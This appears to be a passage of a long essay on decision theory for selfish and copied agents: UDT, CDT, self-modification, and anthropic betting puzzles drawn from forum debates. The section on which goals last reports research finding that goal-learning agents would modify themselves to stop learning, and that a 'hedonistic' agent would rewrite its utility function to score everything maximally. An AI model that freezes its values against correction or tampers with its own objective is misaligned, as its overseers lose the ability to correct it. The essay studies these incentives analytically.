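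The objection seems to remove the puzzle about birth. It doesn't settle what happens after copying, because Left and Right are like two computers that hold the same offset. Left's pointer leads to Left and Right's leads to Right. This is the selfish pattern that a description couldn't produce, and it appears because the pointer's target depends on whose brain it is in.

The commenter had hoped for a tidier definition. He thought "selfish" should mean caring about a particular individual's welfare, including in worlds that didn't come about. He noted that an agent could consistently hold this goal even if it were not that individual. Such an agent would also pay Omega, since the person who collects $10,000 on heads is the same individual.

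In a neighbouring exchange under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai explained that by "selfish" he meant caring about the welfare of a particular individual "(that happens to be myself)", not the same phrase without the parenthesis. The commenter joked that Dai had formally defined selfish to mean selfish.

A third person asked whether a selfish agent has to be the person it cares about, or whether it could be a device in that person's backpack. The difference matters. A device that works only for Ann's welfare has a valid outside-perspective payoff. If you copy the device but not Ann, both devices still work for Ann, so their goals don't conflict. The device is loyal to Ann rather than selfish. Ann is selfish, so copying her produces two people who each want their own welfare.

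### The same code and different goals

Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering an agent's program. He defines a utility function as a function from possible states of the world to real numbers, and says that an agent optimises it if the agent pushes the world towards states with higher values. If two copies of a program with a goal such as "gain resources" run in the same environment, each pushes towards states in which it has the resources itself. By this definition, the copies optimise different utility functions although their code is identical.

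Robert Miles explained in a reply that this happens because the code can use words like "me" and "I". "Maximise the resources that I have control over" is one function when Agent 1 runs it and another when Agent 2 does. The line of code defines a function from world states to numbers only once you specify which agent is running it. An agent that learns from rewards is a simpler example, because each copy works for its own reward signal, and the two signals are physically distinct.

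If a goal is whatever the code contains, the two agents do share a goal, and so do Armstrong's two nationalists. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it doesn't work for UDT, because the formula needs a number for each history. The two numbered copies in Dai's game got the $10 because they ran the same program *and* wanted the same outcome. Skalse's agents show that running the same program doesn't guarantee wanting the same outcome.

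Running the same code can still be useful to selfish copies. If Left and Right get the same offer at the same time, they are like the identical players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they treat their decisions as linked, both give, and each gets two units instead of one. When only Left gets an offer, Right has no matching choice, so the link gives Left no selfish reason to be generous.

### Is "me" the source of the trouble?

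Dai rejects two of his designs because they aren't reflectively consistent, citing in the post that both refuse to pay Omega. A commenter on his 2023 list asks whether *non-indexical* values are any better in an agent that updates. They aren't, because an altruist playing Omega's game with a charity's money would also refuse after updating on tails. The same problem arises in Psy-Kosh's game, where none of the deciders is selfish.

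So counterfactual mugging is mainly a test of updating. The copying case is better evidence against indexical values, because it involves no coin and no disagreement about the facts. A Left who cares only about Left will keep the unit even without updating any prior probabilities.

This doesn't prove that every indexical value is inconsistent. The reader who suggested favouring the original also pointed out that Dai had shown the problem only for some kinds of indexical value, and that there might be a consistent kind that makes sense for humans but that nobody had thought of yet. Someone developing a different theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, also replied to *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Agents in that theory can care only about their own observations, but when several copies exist at once, they all value one another symmetrically. These agents aren't fully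 selfish by the standard of Left and Right either, as the person who replied acknowledged.

It also argues that this is no great loss. On this view, copies who disagree about whose welfare counts are like the saver who grows impatient. Both may describe human psychology accurately, but a rational agent should be able to settle such disagreements by negotiating with itself, and it would always have been sensible to commit to caring about its copies. Dai still called most of his problems wide open. The negotiation would have to happen before the copying, when you stand to gain from an agreement that whoever gets the offer will give. Once Left has received the offer, Right has nothing to trade in return for her giving.

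## Would a selfish agent about to be copied make itself updateless?

Before the copying, you want Left to give the pleasure away, but you can foresee that she will keep it. If you could rewrite your decision procedure first, you would have a reason to, because you get 0.5 units on average if she keeps the pleasure and 1 if she gives it away. In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai likewise concludes that an egoist in this position would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent, though he doesn't say there what kind.

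### How much the other copy has to matter

The figures 0.5 and 1 assume that you care equally about Left and Right. Suppose instead that a share *q* of your concern for your own future goes to Left, who will get the offer, and the rest goes to Right. You can think of *q* as your probability of becoming Left, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. If Left keeps the unit, that is worth q × 1 to you. If she gives, it is worth (1 − q) × 2. Giving is better when

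2(1 − q) > q

which is true whenever *q* is below 2/3. At 0.6 you would still bind Left to give, since giving is worth 0.8 and keeping is worth 0.6. At 0.7 the figures are 0.6 and 0.7, so you would leave her alone.

A selfish person's *q* could easily be above 2/3. Suppose the machine scans you in your chair and builds a second body next door. You might think that you will stay in the chair and that the person next door will be someone new with your memories. Then if the person in the chair gets the offer, your *q* is 1 and you agree with her about keeping the unit. If the offer goes next door, your *q* is 0, and you would willingly bind the newcomer to give up a hundred units so that you could have one. So whether a selfish agent wants to bind its successors, and how much it would make them give up, depends on a view about personal identity that decision theory doesn't supply.

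The size of the stakes matters too. In a simpler case from the forum, somebody makes two copies of you and asks one of them to pay $10 so that the other gets $1 million. You would commit the payer to pay unless more than about 99.999% of your concern was for her. In another case, somebody makes 99 clones, and the original can then either take 100 units for herself, which makes each clone lose 10, or take 50 units without anyone losing anything. If you care equally about all 100 people, the first option is worth −8.9 to you beforehand and the second is worth 0.5. But if more than a sixth of your concern is for the original, you would prefer that she take the 100.

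These weights don't matter if nobody knows who will get the offer. Suppose that after the copying, a fair coin decides whether Left or Right will choose. If the chooser keeps the unit, that is worth ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½ to you. If the chooser gives, it is worth ½ × 2(1 − q) + ½ × 2q = 1. Even someone certain of becoming Left wants the chooser to give, because half the time the chooser will be Right. So Left and Right could still sign an agreement after the copying but before the coin landed. In Dai's case there is no such interval, because Left knows she is the chooser as soon as she knows she is Left.

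### Candy and two buttons

Charlie Steiner, who posts as Manfred, describes a similar conflict in *Selfish preferences and self-modification* (2015). Suppose the machine turns you into A and B, and each starts with ten candies and a button. Pressing A's button takes one candy from A and does nothing else. Pressing B's button takes one candy from B and gives A five.

If you care equally about both, each press of B's button is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = 2 candies to you beforehand, and each press of A's button loses you half a candy. So you want B to press until the candies run out and A not to press at all.

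| What the copies do | A ends with | B ends with | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither presses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B presses ten times | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Both press ten times | 50 | 0 | 25 |

If the copies wake up without knowing which is which, they have to do the same thing, so they can't follow the best policy. Both would still want to press, since 25 is better than 10. Once they learn who they are, A hopes that B will press, and B no longer wants to.

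Selfish copies have an option that Left and Right don't, because candies can be transferred. If A can make an enforceable promise to give B two of every five candies she receives, B gains one candy on each press and A gains three. Both would accept this deal without any change in what they want. But the promise must still be enforceable after they separate, and A must have something that B wants.

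If an agent had already rewritten itself to care about the average or total welfare of its copies, B would press without needing a promise. Steiner asks whether such an agent is still selfish. In one sense it is, because the agent made the change for its own benefit and no stranger gets any candy. But B presses even though she ends up with nothing and knows she will never be A. People have never had to choose between these descriptions when talking about selfishness, because until now everybody has had at most one successor at a time.

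One forum reader objected to binding B at all, asking why current preferences should bind future selves, who presumably know more. He said he would hate to be bound by what he thought about cooties when he was nine. The reply was that greater knowledge doesn't explain the change in preference here, because B learns only that she is B. You could have predicted beforehand exactly what she would want when she learned it.

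In another exchange, somebody pointed out that a slave owner would also want to mould a slave's preferences to match his own, and asked whether we should treat our future selves like that. The reply was that there should be compromise preferences under which both the earlier and the later self do better. That is a good answer for the copies waiting for a coin to choose between them, but a worse one for B, who does better by keeping her ten candies than under any arrangement that makes her press for nothing.

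### A weighted sum in place of "me"

Becoming updateless isn't enough to make Left generous, because a Left who cares only about Left will keep the unit whatever her prior. The earlier self has to change what Left wants or decide in advance what she will do.

These two kinds of change are more similar than they look. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that, for an ordinary agent that can't modify itself, every policy is the best policy for some utility function. One such function assigns maximum utility whenever the agent's latest action matches the policy, and zero otherwise. But a utility function also ranks the outcomes of offers you never imagined, while a commitment such as "give if anyone offers you the unit" covers only the offers you thought of.

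The forum member cousin_it proposed a particular function. A very smart agent, in his view, would modify itself when it first starts running, before it observes anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of the selfish utilities of all its copies, with weights given by its prior probability of being each one. In symbols,

U(h) = Σ wᵢ × Wᵢ(h)

Here *h* is a world history, Wᵢ(h) is the welfare of copy *i* in that history, and wᵢ is the weight on that copy. With weights of ½ on Left and Right, the history in which Left keeps the unit scores 0.5, and the one in which she gives it up scores 1.

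The earlier self had already assigned those values, so adopting U doesn't change her ranking of histories. But it does turn her from an egoist into an updateless copy-altruist. U has no term for "me", so Left and Right both inherit her ranking, and UDT can treat them like the two numbered copies.

Somebody objected that copies weren't special, since any two agents with different goals might gain by adopting a shared one. But cousin_it thought copies were different because agents with identical code reason identically until they observe something. They therefore have nothing to bargain about, whereas nobody has worked out how agents with different code would agree on a shared goal.

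Another reader doubted that many agents could make the change in time. An agent might have to find some external device to reprogram itself, which it can't do without observing the world first. It might not know that it has copies. For many kinds of agent, replacing the utility function would mean rebuilding most of the rest of the agent. For example, two human sociopaths who wanted to adopt the average of their goals would need brains very different from their current ones. cousin_it granted that he was talking mostly about idealised UDT agents, not people.

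### Weights that selfishness doesn't settle

The formula needs weights, and an egoist's existing preferences may not determine them. As with total and average utilitarians, the choice between adding and averaging matters only when the number of successors varies, for example when a coin toss determines whether the agent is copied.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether you are copied. On heads you remain one person, and on tails you become two. Before the toss, you can arrange one of two treats. The first gives 3 units to the one person on heads, and the second gives 2 units to each person on tails.

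| How you combine successors | Treat on heads | Treat on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Average their welfare | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Add their welfare | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | ½ × 4 = 2 |

An egoist who averages across copies would arrange for the treat to come on heads, while one who adds across them would choose tails. Both care equally about Left and Right, and both would bind Left to give. Without copying machines, they would have behaved identically all their lives. If the weights they give Left and Right are probabilities of becoming each person, they must add up to one on tails, which favours averaging, but degrees of concern don't have to. The problem is even harder when the coin decides whether anyone exists and no earlier self exists to choose the weights.

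Repeated copying raises another problem. Suppose you become Left and Right, and the machine then copies Left again. You could split your concern in half at each copying, so that Right gets ½ and each of Left's two successors gets ¼. Or you could give each of the three final people ⅓. If you had to choose between 1 unit for Right and 0.6 units for each of Left's successors, you would choose Right under the first rule (0.5 against 0.3) and Left's successors under the second (0.4 against 0.33).

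Dai had noticed this kind of gap in 2009, when he considered whether people should switch to UDT. Many of our preferences concern what we anticipate experiencing, and he saw no obvious way to translate them into preferences over world histories. For example, if somebody is going to torture you in an hour, should you spend that hour making as many copies of yourself as you can, none of whom will be tortured, so that you have less reason to anticipate the pain?

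If you make 99 copies and average over everyone, the torture gets a weight of 1/100 instead of 1. If you add, the torture counts in full however many copies you make, and the copies change the total only by the value of their own lives. Dai argued that you have to choose between averaging and adding before you can switch to UDT, because UDT needs that choice as an input.

He suggested that where our own preferences are ambiguous, we ask which preference evolution would favour. But he immediately saw that the answer depends on which part of reality you look at. For example, in worlds where lottery numbers always matched the digits of pi, evolution would favour creatures that expected them to. Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to switching, which was that UDT can guide what we do but not what we expect to see next.

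Dai also thought of a way to avoid changing yourself. You could make a copy, modify it to use UDT before it starts running, give it most of your resources, and live an ordinary life under its protection. This might let you keep your sense of a single continuing life, which he admitted he wouldn't want to give up either. But the copy would still need to know whether making 99 more of you counts as protecting you from torture. When a reader asked about the puzzle twelve years later, Dai said he wasn't aware of any significant progress.

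### Why the change doesn't reach backwards

Suppose the machine copies you at noon. If you rewrite yourself at eleven, both copies, Left and Right, inherit the new utility function and care about each other. If the first chance to rewrite comes at one, there are already two agents, and each decides for herself.

When Left rewrites herself at one o'clock, the change has no effect on Right. If Left is selfish and judges the change by its effects, she wants it to benefit her own future. If she expects the machine to copy her again at two, she makes her two successors care about each other. She gives Right a weight of zero. Right does the same for her own successors. Both are now updateless and neither will reconsider, so the conflict that began at noon is permanent.

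Steiner makes the same point about candy. An egoist has reason to become an agent that values copies of itself, but only copies made after the modification.

An agent that follows EDT can sometimes do better. If Left and Right have the same chance to rewrite themselves, and neither knows which of them will receive offers later, Left may take her own generosity as evidence of Right's. Both could then gain by caring about each other. But this evidence no longer helps Left once she alone has received the offer.

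CDT agents behave similarly in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself at noon.

| When the predictor examines the agent | What the rewritten agent does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Before noon | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| After noon | Takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor has not yet examined the agent, becoming a one-boxer causes the predictor to put in the million, at a cost of only $1,000. If the examination is over, nothing the agent does at noon can change what the predictor saw, and becoming a one-boxer loses $1,000. This holds even if the predictor knew that the agent would be able to rewrite itself. The predictor foresaw that the new agent would still take both boxes in this case, and left the closed box empty.

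A CDT agent therefore has a reason to stop updating from noon onwards, but no reason to undo the updating it has already done. The same is true in counterfactual mugging. An agent that rewrites itself before the toss will pay Omega $100 on tails, but one that has already seen tails will make sure it keeps the money.

*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* makes a stronger-sounding claim, that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it. The agent could do this without becoming a UDT agent. It would stop using CDT for predictors and copies that come after the change, but would still treat earlier ones as CDT recommended when it made the change.

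A newcomer to the forum wondered whether this makes UDT unnecessary. An agent that can rewrite itself can also promise to cooperate with everyone who shares the promise, and any copy made afterwards will share it, which solves the Prisoner's Dilemma between those copies. The promise doesn't help two copies who separated before either thought of it, unless each then has her own reason to make it.

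The wish to convert is also weaker evidence for UDT than it may seem. Defenders of two-boxing can say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people, and that it may be rational to make yourself irrational for a million dollars. If a rich enough being paid people to choose whichever option came first in the alphabet, a CDT agent might convert to that rule too. The conversion shows that CDT doesn't recommend keeping CDT in such cases, but this doesn't make the new rule the right theory of rational choice.

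### Freezing values or rewinding them

Most people who thought about becoming updateless would do so only after many observations had told them who they are. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers what they should do, using his design for an agent that stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations.

Such an agent could freeze its values, so that later observations no longer remove anyone from the group it cares about now. Or it could decide that the narrowing was a mistake and restore the values it had at some earlier point. For Left, who has just heard the offer, the result depends on how far back she goes.

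| Values that Left adopts | Whose welfare counts | What she does with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | Left's | Keeps |
| Those from just before the copying | Left's and Right's, equally | Gives |
| Those from before her first observation | Everybody's, equally | Gives |

If Left judges these options by her present values, she freezes those values, because by rewinding them she would lose a unit of pleasure and benefit people she no longer cares about. Dai thinks that an AI of this design would do the same. Everitt and colleagues find the same incentive in agents meant to learn their goals. If such an agent judges its future by its current utility function, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

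Dai thinks humans may be different because we don't judge our way of deciding only by its own standards. We can ask whether our values *ought* to have changed when we learned which person we were, and conclude that they shouldn't have. But once someone accepts this as a reason to return to her earlier values, it is hard to say how far back she should go. Returning to her values from just before the copying gives her a limited concern for her copies, but going all the way back removes her selfishness entirely, and few egoists would see that as a correction of their own values.

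Dai's third option is to keep our apparently irrational way of deciding, perhaps because we value a decision theory that isn't too alien to us. He doesn't choose among the three. Freezing seems to be the only one a purely selfish agent could justify to itself, but it also preserves whatever selfishness the agent happened to have when it learned about UDT.

### Which goals last

In a discussion of what selfishness means, Armstrong considers the stability of a CDT agent that values all its future selves but no other copies. Before it is copied, the agent wants the copies to value each other equally, because this gives it the best expected result. If they inherit its values unchanged, they become rivals. The agent therefore wants its future selves to have different selfish values from its own, so that the overall values stay the same. In his view, the problem doesn't arise for UDT, for CDT with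 commitments made in advance, or for a selfish utility function that values all copies equally.

He concludes that many non-indexical utility functions are stable under self-modification, while most selfish and indexical ones are not. In his view, the only stable way to discount the future is by the same percentage each year, which would keep the impatient saver from changing her mind. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* traces the underlying result to Strotz (1955) and adds that experiments have repeatedly found that animals discount differently. So a saver who foresaw her impatience would have a reason to modify herself even if nobody copied her.

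Values can be stable without being sensible. Armstrong also describes somebody who thinks she is a different person at every moment and cares about none of the later ones. She would soon die of neglect, but she would never want to change her values, because she doesn't care what her later selves do.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known argument that any intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is still pursuing it. Everitt and colleagues examine this argument because a machine that can edit its own code might edit its goals. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways the agent could evaluate the future.

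- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future outcome by the utility function it will have at that time. Its best move is to install a function that gives the maximum score to everything.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts that its present policy will go on making the choices. It sees no difference between modifying itself and not doing so, and may damage itself by accident.
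- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that whatever policy it installs will make the later choices.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. A hedonistic agent assigns maximum utility to every position and loses interest in chess. A realistic agent leaves the function alone because it predicts that it would win fewer games after the change.

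Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. It may still modify itself, for example to run faster, but not in ways that leave it worse off by that function. The proof assumes that the agent's utility and observations depend only on its actions in the world and its past observations, not on the modifications themselves. This excludes a predictor that reads the agent's new code to decide whether to fill a box.

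The model also has only one stream of actions and observations. Before the copying, an egoist reasons as a realistic agent does. She predicts that Left will make the choice and judges the result by her present standard, under which Left and Right each count for half. This reasoning leads the chess player to hand on the same utility function, but it leads the egoist to change hers, because "maximise my welfare" will mean something different to Left from what it means to her now. If she hands on the weighted sum instead, Left and Right inherit her present standard and have no reason to change it again.

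In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when updateless agents keep their own decision procedure. They say that an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. They treat this as a test of rationality, and note that CDT fails it in Newcomb's problem.

According to the theorem for UDT1.1, the version that compares whole policies, an agent in a *fair* world never does strictly better by modifying itself. A world is fair if results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. The proof starts with any policy that includes a self-modification, such as a robot altering its own circuits with a soldering iron. A second policy replaces the modification with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and directly specifies whatever actions the modification would have forced. Both policies produce the same outward behaviour, so in a fair world they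 have the same expected utility. The theorem doesn't apply to a world containing a being who pays people to change how they think, because results there depend on more than outward behaviour.

Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this result. UDT1.1 settles every later action in one calculation, so the earlier self hardly has to trust a later one. They think a realistic theory should cover agents that can't work out in advance what they will do.

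UDT1, which chooses an action for one observation at a time, is more promising in this respect, but it can settle on a bad combination of actions, as it did when it expected itself to ask for $10 instead of $20. To prove that UDT1 also has no motive to modify itself, they first assume that this never happens. Specifically, they assume that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action separately. They call this assumption bold and unjustifiable because it amounts to having the agent believe that its own decisions are good.

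In both theorems, the agent has a single utility function, which applies whatever it later observes. An egoist doesn't meet this condition until she adopts the weighted sum. Once she meets it, she has nothing to gain in a fair world by modifying herself further. Left behaves the same outwardly whether she is bound to give or gives freely, and both are equally good for the earlier self. But an unmodified Left won't give freely, because she ranks the outcomes by her own welfare, so binding her is the only way to get the better result.

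## How much should a selfish person bet when the coin decides whether they exist?

An egoist who expects a machine to copy her can bind her successors because she exists before the copying. In the incubator case, the machine creates one person on heads or two on tails, and offers each the ticket that pays £1 on tails. These people have no predecessor who could have made a commitment for them, so it makes no sense to ask what price a selfish buyer would have committed herself to before the toss.

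For unselfish people, an imaginary creator can set the price. Beluga (2014), in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, supposes that the people-making part of the machine is benevolent and can build into each person a highest price for the ticket. It shares their goal, so it builds in 67p if they are all total utilitarians and 50p if they are all average utilitarians. Beluga thinks this method fails for selfish people, since the creator can't share goals that conflict. It could still try to benefit everyone, but it would have to choose whether to add or average the two people's winnings on tails, and that choice determines whether the price is 67p or 50p.

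Updating doesn't settle the price either, because a selfish thirder pays up to 67p and a selfish halfer up to 50p. People on the forum wanted an answer without first deciding which of the two is right, but they found arguments for both prices.

### The same payoffs as an average utilitarian

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, argued for 50p on the grounds that a selfish person's payoffs match an average utilitarian's. If everyone buys at price *x*, a selfish person gets −x on heads and 1 − x on tails. An average utilitarian assigns the same two values, since the average of two equal gains is the size of either one. If everyone refuses, both get zero. Armstrong's principles about earlier selves and identical agents don't help in the selfish case, because they apply only to agents who want the same thing.

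Armstrong turned this into a principle. Suppose two situations have the same possible worlds, with the same probabilities and the same number of people in each. Suppose the same linked decisions are possible in both, and each decision gives each agent the same utility. Agents who know all this should decide the same way in both situations. Average utilitarians pay up to 50p, so by this principle selfish people should too.

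A CDT agent could object to the mention of linked decisions. In his longer paper, Armstrong replies that selfish agents could see the principle as a deal that each would like the others to keep. The objection doesn't matter much for the ticket, though, because a selfish person gains nothing from what happens to the other person.

Steiner attacked the principle in a different way. Suppose the two tails people live in separate worlds instead of separate rooms. A second toss could arrange this. If the first coin lands heads, the machine creates one person or nobody, depending on the second coin. If the first lands tails, it creates one person either way. The ticket still pays out when the first coin lands tails, so everybody who exists still ends up with −x or 1 − x, as before. But an average utilitarian now values a policy of buying at

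¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

and pays up to 67p. A selfish halfer would also pay 67p here, because her existence rules out the empty world.

Armstrong answered that an average utilitarian cares which people share a world. He then added the requirement that the worlds contain the same number of people. This protects the principle from Steiner's example. But a selfish person cares about nobody else in her world, and the requirement doesn't explain why her price should depend on whether the other tails person lives there or in another world.

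Steiner also asked about a selfish version of Psy-Kosh's game, in which the organiser pays the deciders instead of a charity. Each decider gets $700 for "nay". For "yea" she gets $100 on heads, when she is the only decider, and $1,000 on tails, when there are nine. The ten players exist before the toss, so each can work out which policy is best for her:

- "Yea" is worth ½ × 0.1 × $100 + ½ × 0.9 × $1,000 = $455.
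- "Nay" is worth ½ × 0.1 × $700 + ½ × 0.9 × $700 = $350.

Armstrong pointed out that an average utilitarian gets the same figures by dividing the expected payments among all ten players. The apparent support this gives for equating selfish agents with average utilitarians depends on including the nine people who get nothing on heads. Treating the incubator the same way would mean averaging over both people the machine might create, even on heads, when only one exists. The loss on heads would then be x/2 instead of x, and the break-even price would be 67p. Armstrong gets 50p because his average leaves out the person who was never created.

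### Finding out the room number

Under the same post, Wei Dai asked what happens when a selfish person learns which room she is in. Suppose the machine always uses Room 1 on heads, and Rooms 1 and 2 on tails. Somebody tells her she is in Room 1 and offers her a ticket that pays £1 on *heads*.

Armstrong found that she has two different prices, depending on when she works them out.

| When she evaluates buying in Room 1 | Heads | Tails | Value | Break-even price |
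|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before she learns her room | 1 − x | −x/2 | ½ − ¾x | 67p |
| After she learns it is Room 1 | 1 − x | −x | ½ − x | 50p |

Before she knows her room, she reasons that on tails only one of the two people will buy, and that she is equally likely to be either of them. She therefore counts half the loss. Once she learns she is in Room 1, she knows she is the buyer and counts the whole loss.

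Armstrong accepts that this leaves her "money-pumpable", meaning that a trader can take her money through a series of deals she agrees to. Suppose the ticket costs 60p. Before she learns her room, the policy of buying in Room 1 is worth 5p to her, so she will pay 4p for a contract that obliges her to follow it. If she then learns she is in Room 1, buying is worth −10p to her, so she will pay another 4p to cancel the contract. She has then spent 8p and again has no contract. If she is in Room 2, she has spent 4p on a contract that never applied.

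In Armstrong's view, the news changes her utility as well as her information. If the coin landed tails, she previously valued the average of two people's winnings, and now she values only the winnings of the person in Room 1. A selfish agent that can make commitments should keep to the 67p. She can commit even in the incubator, because she exists for a while before anyone tells her the room number.

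The same two prices come up in the dispute about credences, where Lewis's kind of halfer would pay 67p after the news and a double halfer would pay 50p. Armstrong had hoped to avoid choosing between rules like these, but deciding whose winnings to average amounts to the same choice.

Dai then continued the argument with a case that involves no copying or unusual births. Somebody pulls 100 people off the street and tosses a coin. He tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other one the opposite. You hear "heads". If you are selfish, how much should you pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads?

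Almost everyone would say 99 cents, but Dai argued that Armstrong's method gives 50 cents if the average covers only the people who might be you, namely those who heard "heads". There are 99 of them if the coin landed heads, and each gains 1 − *x*. If it landed tails, there is only one, who loses *x*. Averaging within each world removes the difference between 99 people and one, so the break-even price is 50 cents. Such an agent would ignore any evidence that didn't rule out a whole world. Dai added that in an infinite universe, where someone sees each possible piece of evidence, the agent would never learn anything.

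Armstrong averaged over all 100 people instead, and got the sensible answer:

½ × (1/100) × [99(1 − x) − x]

which is zero when *x* is 0.99. Dai's response was that this isn't what Armstrong had done with Room 1. An average over everyone in the world gives 67p there, even after the news, while 50p comes from restricting the average to people in Room 1. Armstrong's first thought was that a restricted average should also take account of how much likelier people are to hear "heads" when the coin lands heads. The two then agreed to continue on a private chat.

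Dai's example is a strong objection to the 50p price for someone who knows she is in Room 1, but a weaker objection to the original 50p price for the tails ticket. In Dai's example, all 100 people exist before the announcement, so it is clear whom to average over, and each of them would have chosen the 99-cent policy in advance. In the incubator, the people who might have been you include somebody who may not exist, so it is less clear whom to average over.

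### A gnome in every cell

Beluga tried to avoid this difficulty by adding somebody who exists however the coin lands. Suppose each of the two cells already contains a gnome when the machine tosses the coin. If a person appears in a gnome's cell, the gnome adopts her goals and advises her about the ticket.

The gnome faces an ordinary problem about evidence. Somebody is certain to appear in its cell if the coin lands tails, but there is only a one-half chance of this if it lands heads. When the gnome sees a person, it should therefore raise its probability of tails to 2/3. It advises a selfish person to pay up to 67p, and Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore the advice.

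The forum member lackofcheese restated the argument as a choice of policy, so that the gnome doesn't need to update. Before the toss, the gnome doesn't know how the coin will land or whether its cell is the one the machine would use on heads, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Coin | Is this the cell used on heads? | Who appears | Her gain if she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Yes | One person | −x |
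| Heads | No | Nobody | 0 |
| Tails | Yes | One person | 1 − x |
| Tails | No | One person | 1 − x |

The policy of buying is worth

¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x

This is zero when *x* is 2/3, the same price the gnome reached by updating.

But the same gnome gives utilitarians bad advice. It tells a total utilitarian to pay up to 80p, when the right maximum is 67p. She would reach the same 80p herself if she updated by SIA and also counted both tickets. For an average utilitarian, the gnome values buying at ⅓ × (−x) + ⅔ × (1 − x) and recommends paying up to 67p, when the right maximum is 50p. Beluga recognises this as the mistake the deciders make in Psy-Kosh's game.

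lackofcheese traced it to the gnome in the empty cell. On heads, a utilitarian cares about the one person who exists, whichever cell she is in. A gnome that adopts the goals of the person it sees, and otherwise cares about nothing, ignores her losses half the time. A better adviser for utilitarians would adopt the goals of whoever *might* have appeared in its cell, and keep them even if the cell stays empty. Such a gnome would count −x in both of the heads cases.

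| The people in the cells | Gnome that ignores everyone if its cell is empty | Gnome that adopts the goals anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarians | 80p | 67p |
| Average utilitarians | 67p | 50p |
| Selfish people | 67p | 67p |

The two gnomes disagree about utilitarians but agree about selfish people. If the cell is empty, a selfish person who would have been there has no money to win or lose, so lackofcheese counts that case as zero for both gnomes. This makes the argument for 67p look stronger than it did when the gnome was also giving bad advice to everyone else.

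Armstrong still suspected that the gnome in the empty cell was affecting the answer, so he varied its motives. If it adopts the goals of the nearest person, it counts her loss as its own, and the value of buying falls to ½ − x, which makes the break-even price 50p. If it hates the person next door, it is glad when she loses money, so the two heads cases cancel out and the gnomes recommend buying at any price below £1. Armstrong also considered creating only as many gnomes as people, so that no gnome has an empty cell, and again got 50p.

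These variations change only a gnome that never advises anybody, yet they move the price from 50p to nearly £1. Beluga replied with two conditions for when a selfish person should trust a gnome. Its goals must match hers whenever she exists, and it must value every outcome equally when she doesn't. None of Armstrong's gnomes meets both conditions and still serves Beluga's purpose, which was to have an adviser whose existence doesn't depend on the coin.

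The second condition is reasonable if a selfish person doesn't care what happens in worlds without her, but then it assumes the indifference that Armstrong was questioning. The gnome argument shows that this indifference leads to 67p, not that every selfish person has to be indifferent.

Another of Armstrong's arguments for 50p depends on the same assumption. He sometimes thought of a selfish person as halfway between a total utilitarian and a hater, someone who wants money for herself and wants the other person to lose it. Averaging the two cancels her feelings about the other person and leaves only concern for herself. On tails, the hater's gain and the other person's gain cancel. If the hater minds losing money on heads, buying is worth −x/2 to her. Averaging this with the total utilitarian's 1 − 3x/2 gives ½ − x, so the selfish price is 50p.

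But this assumes that on heads the hater treats whoever exists as herself. If only the other person might exist, a thorough hater should be pleased when that person loses money. The two heads cases then cancel, so buying is worth zero to the hater at any price. Averaging zero with 1 − 3x/2 gives ½ − ¾x, so the selfish price is 67p.

Beluga later argued against the gnome, playing devil's advocate. A selfish person might not think that being in the same cell is enough to make whoever would have been there, if the coin had landed differently, *her*. She would pay Omega in counterfactual mugging because the person who pays and the person who might have received $10,000 developed from the same earlier self, but the possible occupants of a cell have no earlier self in common. She therefore sees no reason to single out whoever would have been in her cell, and decides as an average utilitarian would.

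This is a fair objection to defining "me" by the cell, but it doesn't lead to 50p by itself. If she cares only about herself as she actually is, she still needs odds for how the coin landed, and SSA and SIA give different odds. lackofcheese replied similarly that anyone who doesn't know how the coin landed has to decide how much to care about each person she could turn out to be. Beluga wondered whether there might be two coherent kinds of egoist.

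### Whether a duplicate's losses count

Armstrong came to the same view. He accepted the argument for 67p and saw that it didn't need gnomes, but he also thought a selfish person could coherently pay 50p. In the later version of his paper, he explains both prices by distinguishing two kinds of selfish agent, which he calls physical and psychological.

The two people the machine can create are again Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, it creates one of them at random. The table follows Armstrong in giving the value, from Sleeping Beauty's perspective, of a policy of buying at price *x*.

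| World | Prior | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish Beauty | Psychologically selfish Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Break-even price | | 67p | 50p | 67p | 50p |

The two selfish columns differ only when Snow White exists alone. In that case, the psychologically selfish Beauty counts Snow White's losses as her own, while the physically selfish Beauty ignores them.

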